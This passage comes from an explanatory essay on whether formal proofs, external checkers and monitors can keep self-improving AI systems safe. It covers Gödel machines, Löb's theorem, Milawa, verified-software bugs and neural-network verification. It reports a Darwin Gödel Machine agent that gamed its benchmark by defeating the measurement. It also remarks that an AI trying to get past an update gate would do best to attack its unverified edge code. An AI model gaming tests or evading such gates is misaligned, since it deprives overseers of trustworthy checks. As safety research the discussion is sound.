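The gate accepts all five updates, correctly by its own measure, but the program ends up able to do only half of what it could do at the start. The example involves no attempt to deceive the gate and no program that refers to itself.

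Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. The developer has to compare the result with an earlier version's result on the same long test. Version 5 scores 5 on both the short and long tests, so only the old score of 10 reveals the loss. It is an open question how fast the scores can diverge when the system adapts to the schedule of long tests.

### How much a sound gate would block

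These theorems rule out a container that always recognises harm and lets everything else through, but not one that restricts its channels regardless of what the model is doing. They also don't rule out formal constraints, because a gate that accepts only updates with valid proofs can be sound, although it can't judge every possible successor and will refuse some good ones. Löb's theorem raises a separate difficulty about whether a system can trust its successors' proofs. Anyone who argues that neither approach is good enough for self-improvement to begin needs evidence about real systems, because the halting problem doesn't establish that.

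Moser and colleagues show that any fixed proof-based gate misses infinitely many improvements. A computer can list every update such a gate would accept by going through all possible proofs in order, but no computer can list all the true improvements, because that would require recognising every old program that never halts. If the gate missed only finitely many, someone could add those to the first list and obtain the second, which is impossible. We can conclude little from this about the practical effect, since a gate could miss infinitely many improvements and still accept 99% of those that developers propose.

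Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, estimates how many safe updates would get past a gate that proves updates safe, and how many would get past a classifier that predicts their safety from a few features. If safe and unsafe updates look similar, a classifier strict enough to stop nearly all the unsafe ones also stops most of the safe ones. Scrivens considers a million updates, with a total risk budget that allows each unsafe update a one-in-a-million chance of acceptance. Under that budget, he calculates that the best classifier would accept about 87 safe updates per million, while a proof-based gate would accept about 500,000.

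Both figures depend heavily on their assumptions. The 87 applies when the features of safe and unsafe updates differ by one standard deviation. If they differed by three, the same formula would give about 40,000. The 500,000 applies to a gate that can prove half of all safe updates safe, which is more than Scrivens achieved in his own test.

That test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate starts from a version that is safe by some margin m. If L is the fastest rate at which the model's behaviour can change as its weights move, then every version within a distance of m/L is also safe. With a margin of 2 and a rate of 4, for example, the gate can accept any update that moves the weights by less than 0.5. In the test it accepted 35% of safe updates and no unsafe ones.

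Scrivens could only estimate L for this model, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. The updates changed only 147,456 adjustable numbers added to a model of 124 million parameters. The largest case in which he could calculate the bound without estimates had 17,408 adjustable numbers. The 35% figure counts safe updates but doesn't measure how much they improve the model. A gate that accepts only small changes could accept a third of all safe updates and still block the large ones that a developer most wants.

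## Whether a constraint can bind every successor

A gate that accepts only proved updates can be sound, but a self-improvement loop has to stay safe through every update. After many updates, a successor may be writing the proofs, choosing the next design and perhaps proposing changes to the gate. The best-known design for preserving a guarantee across successors is the Gödel machine, which puts the gate inside the AI and lets the AI rewrite the gate too.

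### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can start as any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part writes candidate replacements for the program's own code and searches for a proof of this "target theorem":

expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of continuing to search.

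Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Once the machine finds a proof, it runs the new code, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.

One such proof is meant to cover every later successor. The left side of the inequality counts everything the rewritten machine will do later, including any further rewrites it makes, and the right side counts every better rewrite the machine might find if it waited. The machine may change its utility function, but only if the change scores better under the old one.

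The machine must prove that a rewrite is useful, not that it is safe. Schmidhuber notes that if the environment rewards endless repetition of one simple action, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. After that, no proof check remains for later rewrites, and the machine's successors are only as safe as the original utility function made them.

The machine needs axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, and how the environment may respond. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite it makes is the best available, given those axioms and assuming they are consistent. Consistency matters because inconsistent axioms can be used to prove anything, including that a terrible rewrite is an improvement.

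Ren and colleagues mention a 2012 attempt to implement Gödel machines, but nobody has built a practical one. One reason is how long the search for a proof can take. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among programs that write proofs, and each program's share shrinks exponentially with its length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets a share of 10⁻³⁰. If that program needs a million steps to write its proof, the search takes about 10³⁶ steps. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 30 billion years.

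Modern AI provers search far better than that, so a harder problem is that the needed proofs may not exist. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a programming agent. A testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and nobody has axioms for that.

### Why an agent can't vouch for its own logic

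The Gödel machine also has a problem that better axioms about the world wouldn't solve. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of logic strong enough for arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. Löb's theorem says:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves the conditional, and let S be T with the added axiom "φ is false". Then S proves that T doesn't prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when S is consistent, so S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, S must then be inconsistent, which means that the added axiom contradicts T and T proves φ.

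Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it aims to build a successor that follows the same rule.

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves in T that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. The agent wants to conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. For this it needs, for every action a the successor might consider, the statement "if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe".
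4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only for actions that T already proves safe.

The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action is safe, including the unsafe ones the successor's rule is meant to prevent. For the water tank, it would have to prove that opening the valve wide is safe even when the tank is full, which is false. So the agent can't approve the successor this way, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself.

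Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the "Löbian obstacle" in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent tiles if it produces successors that share its essential properties. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, the question is how an agent can trust its successors to keep goals similar to its own.

The agent could instead try to predict everything its successor will do and prove each action safe. But an agent that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this the Vingean principle in *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report that their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced in *New report* (2015). So the agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, such as "it acts only on proofs", and Löb's theorem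 blocks that kind of reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but they considered proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the obstacle also affects Gödel machines. Schmidhuber can assume from outside that the machine's axioms are consistent, but the machine can't prove it. It therefore can't use the general argument for a rewrite, that the new version will also act only on valid proofs, though it might find some other justification for a particular rewrite.

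### The button that nobody presses

Giving the agent an extra axiom saying that whatever its own theory proves is true would not solve the problem, because by Löb's theorem the theory would then prove every statement. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is that somebody eventually presses a certain button. Each day it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later. Since it trusts that proof, it concludes that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

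They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory avoids it, because it can't assume that what it proves tomorrow will be true and so presses the button today. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents this mistake as well as blocking harmless rewrites, and any way around it has to allow those rewrites without bringing the mistake back.

### Trust that runs out

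The simplest workaround gives each generation a weaker theory than the one before. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because each added axiom covers only the theory below it.

| Generation | Theory it reasons in | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₂ | One that acts on proofs in T₁ |
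| 2 | T₁ | One that acts on proofs in T₀ |
| 3 | T₀ | None by this argument, not even a copy of itself |

The first generation can complete the step that failed before. It proves that its successor acts only on proofs in T₁, and it has an axiom that those proofs are reliable. The second generation does the same with T₀. The third has no such axiom, so the chain stops after two rewrites.

A developer can postpone this by starting with a higher theory. T₇ allows seven rewrites, and T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ allows a million. Starting that high is possible because the rule for building the theories takes only a sentence to write down. At one rewrite a day, a million would last more than 2,700 years, but an agent that edited its own prompts every second would use them up in 12 days. The limit is therefore less severe than a three-generation example suggests. Even so, each successor needs a weaker logic than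 its predecessor, which is odd for a system that is becoming more capable.

Fallenstein and Soares find more promise in an endless sequence of theories, constructed by Fallenstein, in which each theory proves that the next can be trusted. The proof covers only claims of the form "at every time, such-and-such holds", where a computer could check whether it holds at any given time. "The tank never overflows" has this form, but "Somebody will eventually press the button" doesn't, because no check up to a given day can refute it. The method therefore suits limits on what a system may do better than promises about what it will achieve. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares still regarded a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

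### Probabilities instead of proofs

Another approach is to let the agent be very confident in its own reasoning without being certain. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues devised a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. It can determine those probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly, and this inexactness avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference. The system didn't solve the successor problem, because the procrastination paradox reappeared in almost the same form. An agent with only a tiny doubt about its future reasoning can still put off pressing the button for another day.

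Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, also assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it gets more time to compute. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A system that reasons this way comes to trust its own future beliefs without having to prove them right. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the beliefs take to become reliable, and a developer needs them to be reliable by the time a successor is switched on.

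Neither result shows that an agent with well-behaved beliefs would "tile", meaning that it would choose a successor that keeps its way of making decisions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities, but add that he didn't show that such agents tile. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Even a complete theory would leave a small doubt about each successor, and those doubts would add up over generations, as a container's risks do.

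### Putting the checker outside

The main reply is that the developers can vouch for the proofs instead of the AI. They can choose the theory T and the specification, then put every proposed successor through a small proof checker on a machine that the AI can't alter. They believe that T's proofs are reliable for the same reasons that mathematicians trust ordinary set theory. Since the developers are the ones who infer "it is true" from "T proves it", the argument doesn't require a proof within T that T is reliable.

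This works only if the developers ask for the right kind of proof. If they demand a proof that all of the successor's actions will be safe, and the only reason to think so is that the successor will prove each one safe in T, the argument fails at step 3 no matter who checks it. They could instead demand a direct proof of the property, such as that the code never requests more than a certain inflow. Or they could demand only a proof that the successor sends every action through the checker and never tampers with it. That is a claim about the successor's code, and T can prove it without assuming that T is reliable.

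For a large neural network, even the narrower claim may be too hard to prove. The developers would then have to enforce it physically by letting the model reach the outside world only through the checker, as with the gate on the tank. The external checker avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but it may still need a container around the model.

An external checker is also a part of the system that nothing inside the loop can improve. Schmidhuber's optimality argument depends on all the software being modifiable, so a system with such a checker doesn't meet its conditions. In logical terms the loss is probably small, because nearly all the mathematics that engineers use fits within ordinary set theory. Proof length is a bigger problem. Proofs are enormous when the checker accepts only elementary steps, so developers would eventually want to replace it with one that accepts larger steps.

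### Milawa's eleven levels

The theorem prover Milawa has replaced its proof checker ten times in a row, each time with a more powerful one that the previous checker had verified. Its project page, *Milawa*, describes the first checker as short enough for mathematicians to verify by reading it. The final version can use rewriting, case-splitting and other high-level methods that the first lacks.

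Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how this works. Milawa's kernel, which everything else depends on, has 1,700 lines of code, and the first 800 define the original checker. That checker accepts only proofs written out in full, which can be huge. Just defining a function that tests whether an item is in a list required proofs that took up 3.4 million linked cells of data.

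To install a new checker, the user must first prove the "fidelity claim" that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, that formula also has a full proof the original checker would accept. The current checker verifies the proof of this claim, and then the new checker takes over. Because every fidelity claim refers to the original checker, the standard can't drift as one checker replaces another.

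Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle because the claim is only that the original checker could also have proved the accepted formulas, not that they are true. The later checkers accept shorter proofs but can't prove anything new. Whether Milawa's logic is sound is a separate question, and Davis and Myreen had to use another theorem prover, HOL4, to answer it. As Gödel's theorem requires, HOL4 can prove something about Milawa's logic that Milawa can't.

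They also used HOL4 to verify the kernel's code and the software that runs it, including that software's 8,200 lines of machine code. The combined theorem covers the system from the logic down to the processor's instructions and implies that no use of the replacement mechanism can make Milawa prove that true equals false.

Milawa shows that a formal property can survive a series of replacements in working software. It is a favourable case, though, because all its checkers have the same precisely defined job. Developers want an AI successor to do things its predecessor couldn't, so no fidelity claim could require it to do only what the original would have done. Milawa's method is therefore a good model for replacing the checker that guards a self-improvement loop, but a much weaker one for replacing the AI inside it.

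### When the checker or its hardware has to change

How hard it is to replace a checker depends on why the developer wants a new one. If the old checker is only slow, Milawa's method is enough. If the developer wants a stronger logic, the old checker can't certify it, since that would mean proving the consistency of a theory stronger than its own. People then have to decide whether to believe the new axioms, as they did with the first ones. An AI might argue for axioms that would let its preferred successor through, so persuasion matters again here.

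The worst case is a bug in the old checker, because its approval of a replacement is then worthless, and so may be its approval of every AI successor so far. Davis and Myreen note that theorem provers sometimes have bugs that let them accept false statements. Developers can prepare by storing every proof so that a corrected checker can recheck them all, and by running independently written checkers on the same proofs. In 2015, such cross-checking was still difficult for very large proofs. Researchers have since made verified checkers easier to build. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes tools for verifying a checker from its logic down to its machine code.

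Milawa's theorem covers a mathematical model of part of the x86-64 instruction set, so moving to another type of processor would require new machine code and a new proof about it, though the higher levels of the proof could stay the same. No theorem covers the physical chip. Davis and Myreen separate the exact question of what a program does when a machine executes it correctly from the inexact question of whether the machine does so. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as only probably true.

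Redundancy greatly reduces the risk from random errors. Suppose a hardware fault makes a checker accept one invalid proof in a billion. A system that submitted a million invalid proofs a second would get one through about every 17 minutes. If two different computers had to accept each proof, and their faults were independent, one would get through about every 32,000 years on average. Redundancy may not protect against deliberate flaws, because if successors eventually design the chips that run the checkers, both computers could share the same fault. The developer would then need evidence about the chips that didn't come from the systems under inspection.

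### What developers use instead of proof

Most self-improving systems in current use don't rely on proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is still a program that rewrites its own code, but it evaluates each rewrite by testing it. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple programming agent built around a language model whose weights never changed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, and that agent analyzed its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code.

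The system's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the researchers kept the agents that make the changes from improving, or when they removed the archive and always built on the latest version.

To enter the archive, a new agent only had to run and still be able to edit code. It could perform worse than its parent, because a mediocre agent might lead to a better one several generations later. This makes for a good search, but performance is not an invariant, since the system deliberately keeps some changes that make an agent worse.

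Agents could also game the tests. The developers reported that in one experiment an agent got a high score by defeating the measurement without fixing the problem it measured. They discovered this by reviewing the record of the agent's changes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the procedure that maintained its archive and chose which agents to modify. Some of its successors have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too and has achieved gains in several domains. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience as they improve. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes two more successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's descendants will do in the long run instead of relying on the agent's own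 score. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but only within limited periods so that the evaluation target doesn't change too fast.

In that last design, the standard changes over the generations, whereas Milawa compares every checker with the original. Evolving evaluators may be harder to game than a fixed benchmark, but they don't guarantee that the hundredth generation is judged by the same standard as the first.

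Proofs may still be useful for self-improving systems. The developers gave up proving that a change is an improvement, which is the hardest part of Schmidhuber's requirement. They could use benchmarks to judge improvement and still require a proof that each change preserves some narrower property. For example, proving that an agent's new code never writes outside its own folder is much easier than proving that the new code will make it a better programmer.

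## Whether the world and the goal can be written down

Proving that an agent's code never writes outside its own folder is feasible partly because the computer defines exactly what a folder is. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harm, or a complete description of the places where an AI will act. The strongest practical objection to replacing containers with proofs is that a proof covers only a world model and a specification, which can differ from the actual world and from what people want.

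### Two ways to flood a proof

The gate on the 100-litre tank assumes that the drain removes at least 2 litres a minute. Suppose leaves block the drain when the level is 99 litres. The controller requests 3 litres, and the gate calculates 99 + 3 − 2 = 100 and accepts. The drain removes nothing, so the total reaches 102 litres and the tank overflows. The full tank then reads 100, so the gate accepts another 2 litres every minute, and 120 litres an hour spill onto the floor even though every step of the proof is correct.

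Suppose the drain works but the tank holds fish, so the operators also care about temperature. A controller that fills the tank with water at 70°C passes every check, because the specification covers only the water level. If the controller is meant to save money and a nearby factory gives away hot waste water, a more capable controller is more likely to find this option.

The blocked drain is easier to catch because it violates a written assumption that a flow meter can check. The operators don't learn that the hot water was overlooked until the fish die, because it contradicts nothing in the model or the specification.

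### Why Dickson doubts the guarantees

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He first points out that no drone comes with a proof that it can't crash, and no DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it can't make smallpox, though such proofs would be very valuable even without dangerous AI.

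Dickson's closest example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the program wouldn't make it fail. They proved nothing about the physical landing, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

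Other threats are much harder to model than a landing. Whether a new virus is dangerous depends on what it does inside a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Simulating a body would also require data about it. Google scientists needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

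Some threats are hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it out of context, so a rule against misinformation can't simply prohibit false statements.

Dickson expects AI to help much more with proofs than with models and measurements, and thinks major help may come only with superintelligence, which would be too late. That timing is doubtful, given how fast frontier models have improved. However, the AI agents that verified xv6 were also better at proofs than at finding the right concepts for a specification.

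A correct proof about a machine helps only if the actual machine matches the one the proof describes. A buyer could use a laptop to check the proof for a DNA synthesiser and still not know whether the wiring matches the design. Dickson therefore expects guarantees about physical systems to require intensive, continuing inspection. A developer can check its own successor model more easily, by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the running weights with that of the weights in the proof. Outsiders who use the model over the internet can't make this comparison.

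### Cautious models and narrow tasks

Supporters reply that Dickson is criticising a stronger claim than the one they make. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that a specification may include probabilities of harm, so guaranteed safe AI doesn't promise a failure rate of zero. In *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann adds that a world model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

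The tank's owner can apply this idea by assuming that the drain may remove nothing at all. The gate then accepts an inflow only when

x + u ≤ 100.

Now a blocked drain can't cause an overflow. While the drain works, a controller that always requests as much as it can get will keep the tank at 98 litres instead of 100, which is a small loss. But the wider range protects only against errors in something the model already includes. If the model leaves out rain coming in through an open lid, the tank can still overflow.

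Ammann applies the same approach to viruses. A checker would compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This avoids having to simulate an illness. Ammann accepts that the check would also block some useful gene therapies. The specification would still miss a virus that destroys wheat but can't enter human cells. Even modelling the biology may be infeasible. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the modelling that such proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

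Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's essay, offers a simpler solution in which a biosafety board lists the permitted DNA sequences and a gatekeeper would allow only those to be made. The machine only has to compare each order with the list, and he and Tegmark never meant it to work out which DNA is safe. This convincingly answers Dickson's objection about simulating the body, but it relies on the board's judgement and blocks every new sequence until the board approves it.

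Models can still be wrong, which is why guaranteed safe AI includes monitors and a backup controller. Ammann adds that a proof then only has to show that the backup can rescue the system over the next few steps. For the tank, the monitor could be a flow meter on the drain, and the backup could shut the valve. If the drain blocks at 99 litres while 3 litres a minute are coming in, the valve has 20 seconds to close.

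A guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor checks whether they hold, so Hatfield-Dodds isn't persuasive when he objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. His better argument is that advocates focus on closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but on powerful AI in general when they explain why the work matters. (Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that drafted the guaranteed safe AI paper and was offered co-authorship, but didn't believe its core claims.) A backup also requires a safe state to return to. The tank has one, because shutting the valve stops the inflow. A developer can switch off its own copies of a released model, but it can't undo what they have already done.

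Probabilistic guarantees have a similar weakness, because the probabilities need evidence to support them. Suppose the owner claims that the drain has at most a one-in-a-million chance of blocking in any minute. The owner would need about three million minutes, or 5.7 years, without a blockage to support that claim with 95% confidence from observation alone. A newly trained successor has no such record, and its predecessor's record may not apply, especially if the successor can do things the predecessor couldn't.

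### Learning from experience instead

In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) argue against relying on proof, although Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine accepts no change without one. They argue that assumptions about a world this complex are always idealised, inaccurate and incomplete. Once a system meets a situation its designers didn't foresee, the proof is no longer a guide to the system's behaviour. They also mention the Löbian obstacle and the resources needed to search for provable improvements, and they worry that a system could use valid proofs to perfect itself for a goal its designers had got wrong.

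They propose that a self-improving system make many small changes and learn from experience which ones to keep. Its knowledge consists of small pieces called granules. When something unexpected happens, the system adds new granules that might explain it. At first a new granule may only make predictions. It can influence the system's actions only after enough of those predictions have come true, and the system eventually deletes granules that predict badly. In the tank, a new rule about how fast the water drains would spend its first weeks predicting the level without controlling the valve.

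People would teach the system and test it under pressure as it grows. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, compares this to bringing up a child and quotes Steunebrink's reason: "We cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity". Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, wants this teaching to make the system's ethical values stable before the system can use force or persuasion to stop anyone from switching it off.

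This method would correct many errors that a fixed world model would leave, but the system would learn little about events that haven't happened yet. A controller that has never seen a blocked drain may handle the first one badly. Steunebrink and colleagues also assume that the world isn't too deceptive or adversarial, and they want the testing done before the system is capable of deception. Their method suits modern language models poorly, because training can change billions of weights at once and nobody can try out each change separately. It suits edits to a model's prompts and tools better, since a developer can try them one at a time and reverse them.

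The design by Steunebrink and colleagues still requires that the system be unable to modify the routines that generate its goals. Otherwise, people couldn't reliably correct those goals later. This restriction is an invariant, and a developer might be able to prove that the software preserves it. Steunebrink and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to proof.

### Sixteen bugs in verified software

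Bugs in verified software have already shown where assumptions tend to fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the study still found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong data.

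Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Chapar's verified part, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose messages or deliver them twice. A repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's server had a feature that prevented it from executing the same request twice, but the specification didn't require that feature. The researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. So two groups of experts disagreed about what a correct server should do, even though the specification was mathematically precise.

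The other three bugs were in the verification tools. In one case, incompatible files made IronFleet's automatic prover crash, and the program that read its output reported success anyway. The tool would have approved any program, even one that asserted something false. An update gate with this fault would accept every successor while appearing to work normally. A small, carefully checked proof checker would not have prevented this, because the fault was outside the part of the tool that reasons about proofs.

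Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved, although they looked for them specifically during more than eight months of work. By comparison, one year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were prototypes with far fewer features, but the proofs do seem to have protected the parts they covered. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* likewise credits formal specifications with preventing a great many bugs, while noting that they are rarely complete and that programmers still have to turn them into code. (Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in the remaining bugs.)

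The faults were also concentrated in the code at the edges of the proved parts, which was typically only a few hundred lines long. A testing toolkit that the researchers built for this code could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A developer with a verified gate should therefore test its edges intensively. An AI looking for a way past the gate would probably do better to start with the edges than with the proof.

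### What anyone can prove about a neural network

Most successors will be neural networks, so developers would like proofs about the networks themselves. Researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer. For an image classifier f and an image x, the property is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which each pixel differs from x by at most ε.

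A proof for one photograph of a cat covers every slightly altered version of that photograph, but it doesn't cover the next photograph.

Nobody can try every altered version of an input, so a verifier sends a range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose one unit calculates 2a − b and replaces any negative result with 0. If a is between 1 and 1.2 and b is between 0.5 and 0.6, the output must be between 1.4 and 1.9. The verifier repeats this calculation for every unit in each layer.

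The ranges can become too wide to be useful, because simple methods don't account for how the numbers are related. If a is between 0 and 1, a simple method puts a − a between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. The verifier can get tighter ranges by splitting the problem into cases, such as whether a unit's result is positive or negative. But 50 undecided units can require up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion. Good verifiers avoid most of these cases, but the growth in cases helps explain why large networks are so difficult to verify.

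An annual competition shows what researchers are attempting. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The table lists some of the problems, which competing teams and other researchers proposed. The presence of a large network in the table doesn't mean that anyone solved all the problems about it.

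| What the network does | Adjustable numbers | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The aircraft returns to a stable state from a given region |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | When demand changes slightly, any violation of the grid's limits stays within a tolerance |
| Classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
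| Classifies large images | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change slightly |

The transformers are the most relevant to language models, which use the same kind of architecture. The team that proposed them also had a verifier in the competition. It gave the transformers only two or three layers because full-sized ones are so hard to verify, and these smaller versions classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

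In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved some properties of parts of real language models, mainly GPT-2. To understand what a model is doing, researchers often train a simpler network to imitate part of it and then read that network's features, which have human-readable labels. An auditor might block a request because a feature labelled "cultivating a pathogen" is active. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the imitation could differ from the real layer when someone replaces words with synonyms. They had to treat each layer separately because their verifiers can't yet handle the whole model.

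At one layer, better training of the imitation reduced the proved limit by about 90%. But the researchers could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 after rewording. They attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym. An auditor who relied on these features could therefore approve a dangerous request because of a harmless-looking change in wording.

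Other results cover smaller networks or narrower claims. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how a transformer distributes its attention for inputs close to a given one. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes proofs about the overall performance of toy transformers that find the largest of several numbers or do modular addition (clock arithmetic). Researchers wrote those proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) deals with small circuits and explicitly doesn't aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. When its researchers couldn't verify the circuits they found in trained models, they built verifiable circuits instead.

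*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that formal solvers still work only on small networks. Most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantee. The paper predicts that researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. That would be a major advance, but proving that a model gives the same answer when a prompt is slightly reworded wouldn't show that the answer is safe.

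### Checking what comes out

Omohundro thinks proofs about the inside of a transformer are unlikely to be practical, and would instead rely on a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The gatekeeper's work doesn't depend on the size of the network. For example, comparing a DNA order with a list takes the same effort whether the order came from a model with a thousand parameters or a trillion.

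*BEAVER* (2025) describes a way to prove limits on the probability that a language model's answer to a given prompt will obey a given rule, without explaining how the model produces the answer. The method explores possible answers token by token and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the answers explored so far that obey the rule have a total probability of 70%, and those that break it have a total of 5%. The other 25% is unexplored, so the true chance of an answer that obeys the rule is between 70% and 95%. More exploration can only narrow that range. The result applies to only one prompt at a time, and somebody still has to write the rule.

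For most tasks, a gatekeeper can check the output without proving anything about the network that produced it. But when the output is a successor, it is itself a neural network, and verifying how it will behave requires the kind of proof that Omohundro considers impractical. The gatekeeper could instead check each of the successor's outputs, but then it would have to stay in place after the successor is released, and it would need a specification for everything the successor does.

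### Where AI research falls on the scale

Specifications are most credible in mathematics, where a theorem states exactly what its proof must show. They are also credible for compilers and operating-system kernels, although experts can leave things out, as IronFleet's experts did. Physical control is harder to specify but can still be suitable. Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI for power grids, supply chains and research and development processes, where the science is well understood and the outcome doesn't depend on one individual's decisions. Engineers already write a grid's voltage and power-flow limits as inequalities, which provide most of what a specification needs.

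Tasks that depend on language and human judgement are at the other end. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. Nobody has a formal specification for "gives good advice" or "doesn't manipulate the user", let alone for "helps humanity".

AI research tasks vary in how completely their goals can be written down. If an AI rewrites a training program to run faster, the developer can require the new version to produce the same numbers as the old one. That is a credible specification, and the tools used for other verified software might be enough to prove that the new version meets it. If the AI's task is to raise a benchmark score, the target is precise but covers only part of what the developer wants. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement also slows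 or stops once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish.

The safety of a successor is among the hardest things to specify. A general-purpose model will give advice, write programs and talk to people, so its specification would have to cover all the uses that nobody has yet specified, including the chatbots that Ammann excludes. Ammann's recommendation of research and development processes applies better to how a laboratory runs than to the models it produces. A developer could plausibly specify, and perhaps prove, that no training run exceeds its computing budget or that no agent can edit the update gate, but neither proof would establish whether the resulting model is safe to release.

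## The case for using both

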